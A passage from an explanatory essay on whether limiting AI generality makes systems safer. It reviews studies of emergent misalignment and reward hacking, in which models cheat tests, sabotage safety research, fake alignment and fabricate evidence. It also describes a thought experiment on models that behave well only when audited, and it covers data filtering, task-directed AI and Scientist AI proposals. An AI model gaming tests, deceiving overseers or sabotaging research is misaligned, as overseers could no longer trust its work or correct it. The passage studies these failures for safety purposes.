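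Both affected models had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to show a bigger effect. Larger models are usually more capable, so the problem might get worse as models improve. But the evidence on size is mixed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier work that found the effect across model families and sizes. It also says the reason narrow examples have such broad effects is still contested.

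One explanation is that a general model has already learned what badly behaved characters are like, and the narrow examples push it towards acting like one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes this view. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) offers some support for it, describing similar results from narrow training on medicine, finance and extreme sports, and similar internal patterns in models that researchers had fine-tuned separately. A program that can only complete code has no such character to adopt. Training it on insecure code would teach it to write insecure code, but would not change its opinions about humanity, because it has none.

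The effect may also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers corrected for length, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. So some of the measured changes may depend on superficial features of the data.

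Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early usually avoids misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps, before it showed any measurable misalignment. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early could avoid it completely and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned. But to know when to stop, a developer has to test the model on subjects unrelated to its task, and a developer who thinks of the model as a narrow system has little reason to run those tests.

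### Learning to cheat in training

The insecure code examples were deliberately bad. A more realistic concern is that a model might learn something similar by accident, from an objective its developers thought was good. For example, developers often teach a model to program by rewarding it for passing automatic tests, and it may learn to pass them without solving the problem. Researchers usually call this kind of specification gaming "reward hacking".

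In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained models on coding tasks with flaws that made reward hacking possible. Models that learned to exploit these flaws also misbehaved elsewhere, sabotaging safety research, cooperating with people who had bad aims and pretending to be better aligned than they were.

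The researchers prevented most of this wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked. This result suggests that the damage comes partly from what the model learns about itself. A model rewarded for hacking that its instructions forbid learns to do something it associates with bad behaviour, and it has less of this to generalise from when the instructions allow hacking. Preventing the hacking and giving the model more varied safety training also helped.

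Outside researchers couldn't check Anthropic's training methods directly, so they tried to reproduce the results with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models at AISI for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In their first experiment, they described the flaws in the coding tasks and explicitly asked the models not to exploit them. Every model still learned to exploit them under most settings. Wider misalignment appeared much less consistently. In the four runs they singled out as worst, the misalignment rate averaged between 4% and 6.4% across all their tests.

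Most of the increase came from one test. A model working for a trading firm learns that its role will grow if a human colleague turns out to have broken the rules, and it can fabricate the evidence. When Golechha and colleagues taught models about the flaws through invented documents instead of instructions, one small model fabricated evidence in 65% of trials. The same model misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on the other tests they list, so a single average doesn't show how much its behavior varied between tests.

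Jose and Stastny (2026) got clearer results in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it could usually pass only by cheating. The model became clearly more misaligned in runs where it learned to cheat, but not in runs where it didn't. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

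They also tried to change the model's beliefs before this training by giving it about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to help developers find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, which is the opposite of what a developer relying on its statements would have expected.

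AISI's experiments found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, but Golechha and colleagues agreed in a discussion of their post that low rates and wide margins of error made those results hard to interpret. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites evidence that even where the method works, inoculated models can still produce the bad behaviour when prompted for it. It also cites evidence that after some other remedies, the behaviour can reappear in particular contexts, including after harmless prompts.

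Another team trained two large open models on a wider range of coding tasks, without telling them about the flaws. Both became frequent reward hackers and sometimes hacked in unfamiliar settings, but showed essentially no wider misalignment. The team's best guess was that the models had learned a collection of tricks instead of a new character. Some researchers also say they know of unpublished earlier attempts that failed, so the published results may make the effect look more common than it is.

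The evidence is therefore strong that a flawed reward can teach a general model to cheat at similar tasks, but weaker that it will make the model malicious. The cheating alone could be serious, because a model that learns to fake test results in one job can also fake them in any other job with similar tests. A narrow system does only one job, so its cheating can't spread to others.

### Can a limited task have a limited goal?

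Some researchers think a narrow assignment can't contain a system able to do very difficult scientific work. Nobody knows in advance the steps for a task such as curing cancer, so people can only describe the outcome they want, and the system has to overcome obstacles that nobody predicted. These researchers argue that a system that can do this can probably also overcome obstacles that people put there on purpose, such as security measures.

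Like the objectives that Marklund and colleagues study, a goal of this type depends only on the outcome. In simplified notation,

$$I(a ; g \mid s) \le \epsilon$$

Here $a$ stands for the system's early actions, $s$ for the state of the world afterwards and $g$ for the goal. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another, and $\epsilon$ is a very small number. If you already know the final state of the world, knowing what the system did barely helps you work out whether it achieved its goal. "Win this game" meets this condition if only the recorded result counts, but "Win with legal moves" doesn't, because a fair win and a fraudulent one can leave the same result on the record.

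People can add rules for how the system acts, but these researchers expect a capable system to find gaps in any rule that gets in its way. They accept that simpler jobs, such as writing fairly easy code, don't need such a system and can be useful and safe.

They also argue that splitting a large project into small tasks would not help much. Suppose a research assistant does the equivalent of four hours' work at a time, very quickly, and then reports back. To speed up research 30 times, a scientist who works 12 hours a day would need 360 hours of work from it each day, or 90 tasks. The scientist would have to assign a new task every 8 minutes, which leaves little time to understand the last one. The assistant would also have to remember what it learned, or it would spend most of each task catching up. With that memory, it could make plans that last longer than four hours.

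The figures depend on the speed-up being enormous. If the scientist wanted to work only three times as fast, he or she would have nine tasks a day and 80 minutes to check each one. So the argument is a good reason not to expect small tasks to contain a system that replaces a whole research field, but it is much weaker for a system that sorts a company's invoices.

Critics of the general argument reply that a system trained only on its outputs in a closed domain has no incentive to affect the world outside it. For example, if developers train a system to write mathematical proofs and score it only on whether each proof is valid, controlling a power station would not improve its score. This seems right for a closed system such as a chess engine. It is less convincing for a language model, which has learned a great deal about the world before its training on proofs begins. The system that scores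 the proofs is also part of the world, so a model that can reach it can improve its score without doing any mathematics.

One participant in an online debate about AI takeover took the more moderate view that deliberately building "narrow" systems could significantly postpone the point at which alignment problems become fatal, though not indefinitely. The participant used "narrow" for systems with short-term, well-defined goals, even if their abilities are broad.

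The worry was that correcting short-term cheating might teach a model to cheat over longer periods. Suppose a company rewards a model for software that runs well in its first hour of use. The model might learn to write software that hides faults for an hour. When the company notices, it trains the model not to do this. The model might then learn to be honest, or it might learn to hide faults in ways that the company won't discover later either. In the second case, the company has trained the model to plan much further ahead, even though it only wanted help with a short task.

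Selection alone could cause this. In an invented example, a company has 100 models that would all cheat if they could get away with it. Of these, 95 plan only for the next hour, while 5 plan further ahead and behave well whenever they might be caught. Each audit catches half of the remaining short-sighted models, and the company discards them. After five audits, about 3 short-sighted models remain, along with all 5 of the others. The company has removed most of the cheating it could see, but most of the models left are the more worrying kind, which behave well only when they might be caught.

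Another participant doubted that models could hide their tampering so well. Some of the damage would show up, and the companies using the models would have a strong reason to investigate because it would hurt them. The reply was that companies often fix a symptom when that is cheaper than finding its cause. Who is right probably depends on the job, because a company will soon notice unpaid suppliers but may never notice a slightly biased forecast.

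Suppose the firm with the invoices sets the objective of clearing the backlog as fast as possible and forgets to mention accuracy. A narrow program might put invoices in the wrong categories. A general model that can only choose categories would make similar mistakes, or fewer if it acted on what the firm obviously meant. But if the firm also lets it edit the accounts, it could clear the backlog by marking invoices as paid. The mistake in the objective is the same each time, but generality makes it more dangerous when the model also has access that it can use in ways the firm didn't consider.

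## Does making a system less general make it safer?

The firm with the invoices could protect its accounts by buying a program that can only sort invoices. Researchers have proposed ways to restrict much more powerful systems too, but few of their proposals reduce the number of domains in which a system is competent. Most restrict something else:

| Proposal | What it limits | What can stay broad |
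|---|---|---|
| Task-directed AI | How far the system pursues each goal | Knowledge and skills |
| Comprehensive AI services | The job that each service does | The range of work the services do together |
| A ban on combining autonomy, generality and intelligence | The combination | Any system that lacks one of the three |
| Scientist AI | Goals and actions | Knowledge |
| Data filtering | Knowledge of a dangerous subject | Everything else |

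None of these corrects a wrong objective. They can only limit what happens when a system pursues one.

### Goals that a system can finish

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, describes a general AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. If someone asks it to paint a car pink, it paints one car and stops. The alternative is an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own and always has a reason to do more.

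In the factory example, a system told to maximise output reduces safety almost to zero. If the owners ask for 7 units of output, the system can stop with 3 units of safety left, and the true value is 3.04. The objective still omits safety, but most of the harm came from maximising output.

A system with a target may still overshoot it. Suppose breakdowns sometimes reduce output by up to 2 units. A system that maximises its chance of producing at least 7 would aim for 9, which leaves 1 unit of safety and a true value of 2.20. The owners therefore have to limit both the target and the effort the system puts into making sure it meets it. Arbital lists this as an open problem, called mild optimisation.

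A system with a limited task can also do harm while completing it. The program in the flash crash only had to sell 75,000 contracts, and it stopped after twenty minutes, but the way it sold them caused harm. Preventing this would require what Arbital calls low impact, which means completing a task with as few side effects as possible. That is also an open problem, and a careless definition of "impact" could make a system go to extremes to minimise it.

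A task-directed system could ask its user what an order means before carrying it out, but this helps only if the system detects that the order is ambiguous. The order to predict costs was unambiguous, so the care software would have had no reason to ask whether the hospital really meant medical need.

In a discussion of the entry, one critic argued that a system that keeps asking people for instructions would be at a huge disadvantage, because people would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision. The critic proposed a system that usually predicts what a person would say and only occasionally asks. The critic thought this system would be dangerous only if its predictions were wrong or the original system was already dangerous, and that it would easily predict that its user doesn't want to die.

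The reply was that making a burrito, avoiding unnecessary side effects and reporting any large ones is much easier than predicting everything people care about. A powerful search for plans that people would approve might also find one they would approve by mistake. This is the problem Gao and colleagues measured, with predicted approval as the proxy. The critic answered that the system would predict instructions, not search for plans that fool its predictor. That would avoid the problem, but only if no other part of the system searched for such plans.

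Arbital suggests that limited tasks might reduce the difficulty of building a safe general AI only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Limited tasks also create a temptation for whoever gives the orders, since a system that does what it is told could give them a lot of power over everyone else.

### Dividing the work among services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each provide a service, such as translating languages, designing a product, or developing new services. Together, these systems could eventually do any work people want to automate, but no single system would pursue a goal of its own across all of it.

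Drexler argues that the services don't all have to be narrow, because a system can have broad knowledge and still focus safely on one task. A translator, for example, does better if it knows enough about cooking and medicine to tell which meaning of a word fits. He also argues that strong optimisation for a bounded task can constrain what a system does. This is plausible if the task is specified correctly. Pan and colleagues' traffic controller also had a bounded task, but more optimisation power led it to leave cars stuck on the slip road.

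Dividing the work among services can confine the effects of a wrong objective to one service, and other services can check the result. But dividing the work also creates more objectives to get right. If ten services each have a 5% chance of a serious error in their objective, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If the service that develops new services has such an error, it could pass the error on to all the others.

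The services might also work together in ways that nobody intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that narrow agents could collude. Drexler thinks people can readily prevent collusion because it is fragile. Simple narrow systems probably cannot collude deliberately, since they would have to model each other and find a way to coordinate. But they can still make each other's errors worse, as happened in the flash crash, when traders' computers passed contracts back and forth and the selling program treated this trading as a sign of demand.

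This arrangement also combines specialised systems into something general. Armstrong doubted that very different specialised systems would combine well, but a commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggested that the closest thing to general intelligence might be a module that acquires skills by producing new specialised modules. Drexler's service for developing services would do much the same. If it worked well, the collection of services would have the abilities of a general system, and its safety would depend on people keeping control of its purpose.

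Drexler accepts that services could help people build dangerous agents, give more power to people with bad aims, and make seductive or addictive products easier to create. A feed that optimises engagement is already a bounded service, so this proposal would not change its objective.

### Barring a dangerous combination

A law could allow powerful narrow systems and prohibit the most worrying general ones. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He defines full AGI as a system that would match or exceed the most capable people in all three. He wants governments to stop developers from building such systems, and especially superintelligence, until people know how to do it safely.

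He proposes four kinds of measures:

- Developers would measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI.
- Governments would set hard limits on that computing power, with security features in AI chips to help enforce them.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, which means they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. More limited systems could qualify for protection from this liability.
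- The most dangerous systems would need strong safety guarantees before anyone built or released them, while weaker or more specialised ones would face lighter rules.

Aguirre thinks the limits are enforceable because only a few companies make specialised AI chips. The liability rule would also give developers a financial reason to leave out a property their product doesn't need.

The proposal addresses cases where generality gives a system new ways to pursue a wrong objective, and autonomy lets it use them before anyone intervenes. It does much less about narrow systems. The software that scored patients by cost needed very little computing power, and neither it nor the flash-crash program was general. Armstrong's drug designer would be highly intelligent in its domain but not general, and it wouldn't act by itself. Aguirre expects the systems he would allow to be disruptive, but thinks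 society can govern their risks as it governs those of other powerful technologies.

Making a system less general may make it safer in most cases, but a missile-defence system that can launch weapons by itself is an exception. It would be narrow, so a rule based on generality wouldn't cover it, but it could still start a war. Such a rule therefore has to be combined with rules about which decisions any system can make without a person.

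### Answering questions without pursuing goals

Bengio and colleagues also identify three pillars of agency. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, affordances are the actions available to a system, and goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a program trained only to give accurate probabilities is not. They argue that a system needs all three to cause the loss-of-control disasters they describe, so removing any one would prevent most of them.

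They propose a "Scientist AI" that keeps the intelligence, has no goals and can do nothing except give probabilities as answers. One part, the world model, generates theories that explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, uses those theories to answer questions. If $D$ is the data, $X$ a question, $Y$ a possible answer and $\theta$ a theory, the ideal answer is

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, \theta)$$

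The system calculates how likely the answer would be under each theory, then averages the results, giving more weight to theories that fit the data and have short descriptions. Each additional bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.

This averaging could help with instructions that have more than one meaning. Suppose someone tells a route planner to avoid danger. There is an 80% chance that this refers only to crashes between vehicles, and a 20% chance that it also covers heavy traffic near children. A proposed route past the school has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous in the first sense and a 50% chance in the second. A system that settled on the likelier meaning would report a risk of 0.1%. The average is

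$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.10$$

If the city allowed a risk of at most 1%, the route would fail the check. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI this way, as a guardrail on the actions of other systems, including narrow agents such as self-driving cars.

The guardrail would catch an error only if at least one plausible interpretation of "danger" covered the harm. If every interpretation left out noise, the average would too. The guardrail also wouldn't help if someone asked the wrong question. The care software also only made predictions, and more accurate ones would not have corrected the choice of cost as a stand-in for need. But limiting a system's agency instead of its knowledge has an advantage here, because a system with broad knowledge could also have answered a question about whether cost is a fair measure of need.

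The approach also raises technical doubts. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because it would have a single correct answer to aim for. But real systems can only approximate that answer, and researchers have tried the methods only on fairly small problems with short theories. A prediction can also influence the events it describes, as when a forecast affects an election. To prevent this, the system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world.

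### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also try to keep a general model ignorant of one dangerous subject. The companies that try this usually do so after the model has learned the subject, by training it to refuse questions or by disrupting the way it processes the material. These changes are often easy to undo. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and a few hundred steps of retraining have usually been enough to recover the knowledge.

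O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing the material before training starts works better. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). One model learned from all the data, and the others from versions without documents that might help someone understand biological weapons.

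They filtered the data in two stages. First, a program looked for terms on a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. It used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

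The models were hard to test properly because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, compared with 25% for random guessing. The test score was therefore a poor proxy for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

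On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, over ten times as many as models protected by the best existing methods. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, the main method they used for comparison, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

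This is strong evidence that filtering creates a more durable gap in a model's knowledge than later training does. However, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that someone who can run 100 could probably run thousands more. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They think the bigger obstacle may be obtaining good material, since the test and dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to create. The models were also small and less capable than others of their size, and the tests covered harmless background knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

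The filtered models could still use the missing information when given it, and did well on a test of 1,000 questions when each came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use these passages, so it works well alongside filtering, but no combination withstood both retraining and supplied passages. A model that can search the web may recover much of what its developers removed, though this matters less if the person using it could have run the same search.

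Filtering mainly addresses misuse. It could also limit what a system does with a wrong objective, because a system that has no knowledge of viruses can't use them to pursue any goal. But filtering isn't an option when the system needs the dangerous subject for its task, as with Armstrong's drug designer, which would have to be trained on biology.

Filtering training data also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data, which sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, but that a model can behave badly without knowing anything precise. If they are right, removing every description of cheating from a model's training data wouldn't reliably stop it from learning to cheat when its objective rewards cheating.

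### A circuit that became a radio

People who restrict a system have to know which restrictions it could get around. An experiment at the University of Sussex shows how hard this can be, even with a system that has no knowledge at all. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio* describes a search for an electronic circuit that oscillates, that is, produces a regularly repeating signal. A computer searched by trial and error on real hardware. It set switches connecting ten transistors, measured what the circuit did, and kept and recombined the designs with the best scores.

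The target was a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. The score was

$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right) & \text{if } f > 60 \\[2ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60 \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the signal, $f$ its average frequency and $k$ a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency measured, $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$, is largest when the signal is steady, and the last part is largest when the circuit hits the target. Layzell rewarded strength even if the signal was noise, because transistors are very unlikely to start oscillating by chance and the search needed a starting point.

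Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to meet the objective, which didn't require a circuit to generate its own signal.

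Other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because it had become part of the circuit. Others stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, uses the radio as an example of unintended consequences in narrow AI and expects those of general AI to be far worse. The radio is better evidence for the first claim than for the second. It shows that a search without any general ability can use things outside the domain its designers had in mind. But the radio only picked up existing signals. It couldn't have changed what the other computers were doing, and nobody was at risk.

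A narrow system can pass a test because of something peculiar to the test. For example, a medical device that worked only near a particular piece of laboratory equipment could hurt patients in a hospital. Bird and Layzell argue that this kind of surprise is practically impossible in a simulation, because a simulated circuit can only use influences the experimenter included. So a narrow system that stays within software is easier to contain, at least until people use its designs in the real world.

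### A tool and its user

Restrictions on a system don't apply to its users, which is why Wei Dai, in the discussion of *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, didn't consider narrow tools safe. In Armstrong's model, a tool with scores of (100, 0, 0) has no power by itself. If it combined perfectly with a person at (10, 10, 10), the pair would score (100, 10, 10) and have a power of 10,000, ten times the person's own.

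A Scientist AI has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, then carrying out the answers. The user could also write a program to do this automatically. They propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but stress that technical measures aren't enough without laws and international agreements.

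A human user can also make a tool safer, because people often notice when advice would hurt someone. But users can only catch the harms they can see. A driver can refuse to turn into a river, but can't see that thousands of other drivers are getting the same directions past a school. Together, those drivers can cause harm that the tool couldn't cause on its own, without any of them recognising it. A user's judgement also offers no protection if the user wants to do harm.

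Wei Dai didn't think using narrow AI to police AI would solve this problem. He found it hard to imagine a narrow system that could stop all dangerous AI but couldn't also be used as a weapon, for example to destroy another country's computer networks. He expected governments to compete to build such systems, and thought this would at best delay the problem a little.

### Would agents replace tools?

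Even if tools are safer, people may prefer agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained that tools and agents both calculate which action would score best, but an agent then performs the action, while a tool displays it for a person to consider. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route, but tricking people into following it would serve none of its goals. Karnofsky thought that even very advanced AI could work like this, and that it would be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent.

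The writer Gwern Branwen disagrees in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, partly on economic grounds. If a person takes up a fraction $h$ of the time needed for each decision, speeding up everything else can never make the process more than $1/h$ times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half the time could at most double its speed, and would lose to a firm that made its decisions without people. People may also stop improving the decisions much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes.

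His other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, when to run an experiment and how long to think will learn more efficiently than one that can't. An agent could also answer questions and take no other action, as a tool does, so it should do at least as well as the tool.

That last step has the same form as the inequality for the chess-playing models, where adding options could only raise the best available score. It is true of the score, but the score may not measure what people want. If the objective is wrong, the agent's extra options could make it worse than the tool.

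Supporters of tools reply that prediction from a fixed body of data supplies most of the intelligence in modern AI, so an agent can be a tool with fairly little added. That makes tools more useful than Gwern suggests, but it also makes them easier to turn into agents. Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to let AI make strategic decisions, as opposed to routine ones. This seems right for a company that can take a week to choose which market to enter, but not for one that has a second to choose which shares to buy.

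Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading AI companies were focusing on general agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, attributes this to customer demand, and adds that training models to be effective tends to make them behave more like agents even when developers don't intend it. But Gwern's argument doesn't show that people have no choice. If the same rule slows down every trading firm, none of them loses business to a faster rival. Exchanges' circuit breakers already work this way, and Aguirre wants legal limits instead of voluntary ones for the same reason.

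Another worry is that a tool might recommend using an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that someone who asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal will want the plan to make good use of every available resource, and the AI itself is one of the most useful. The best plan might therefore be to let the AI act directly. A system could only recommend this if it represented itself as something a plan can use. A route planner's list of roads doesn't include route planners, so narrowness does protect against this problem.

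*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* accepts the danger but doubts that it is an argument against tools in particular, because anyone who could build a safe general AI could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous one. It also quotes a later statement in which Drexler says he takes the importance of concerns about agents for granted.

### Too little knowledge to notice a mistake

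Making a system less general can make a wrong objective more harmful, because the system may lack the knowledge needed to recognize the error. Krakovna imagines asking a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible without telling it to obey speed limits or avoid pedestrians. A human driver would know what the passenger meant, but the car's developers would have to think of everything that matters in advance, and common sense is hard to write in code. She expects companies to build some common sense into their products, because nobody would buy a household robot without it, but she doubts that this will be enough for general AI.

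Developers can keep a system narrow and have a language model review its objective, as they could for the radiation planner. The review could catch a mistake that the narrow system would miss, without putting a general system in control, where it would have more ways to exploit the mistake. The reviewing model needs no access to the steering wheel or the hospital's records system. If the review is wrong, the narrow system is no more dangerous than before, unless people trust the review and become careless.

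### Could narrow AI supply most of the benefits?

A central question for all these proposals is how much people would give up by building only limited systems. Aguirre thinks AI tools could transform medicine, speed up science, and improve education and democratic decision-making, and that people can get the technologies they hope AGI will bring without building AGI. Drexler similarly argues that general agents offer no compelling value beyond what a collection of services could provide.

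Supporters of narrow systems have good examples. AlphaFold made a major contribution to biology by solving one problem, and web search and statistical software help scientists in every field. One supporter compares narrow systems to the specialised cells that make up nearly all of the human body. Stem cells can turn into many other types, but they are more prone to cancer, and the body keeps relatively few of them. The comparison illustrates the trade-off, but how cells evolved isn't evidence about software.

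Critics doubt that the hardest problems can be divided neatly into narrow tasks. Predicting a protein's structure is a well-defined task with plenty of data and a clear way to check the answer. But much of the work of curing a disease is deciding which question to ask next, and nobody has a dataset for that. MIRI noted that a medical AI that became good enough at this might no longer be narrow.

The two sides may be thinking of different benefits. Narrow systems seem able to provide many valuable advances where people can define the problem, with scientists deciding how to use the systems. They are less likely to replace the scientists. Aguirre considers that an advantage because he wants people to keep those jobs, but a company hoping to automate research would think most of the value had been lost.

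Even if narrow AI could supply nearly all the benefits, a developer might still build a general system to get the rest, or because training one model is cheaper than training a thousand. Everyone would bear the risk from that system, including people who had been satisfied with narrow AI.

### What developers have done so far

The leading companies have mostly built more general systems and added safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions when it released ChatGPT Agent. These measures restrict what users can get from a model without removing its abilities.

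Some developers have also tried to limit what their models learn. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, among others, have publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data. None of them explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they tested the result, so outsiders can't tell whether filtering limited these models' knowledge as much as it did in *Deep Ignorance*.

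Seven of the ten people who produced *Deep Ignorance* worked at the British government's AI Security Institute. The team released its models so researchers could study how removing part of the training data affects a model.
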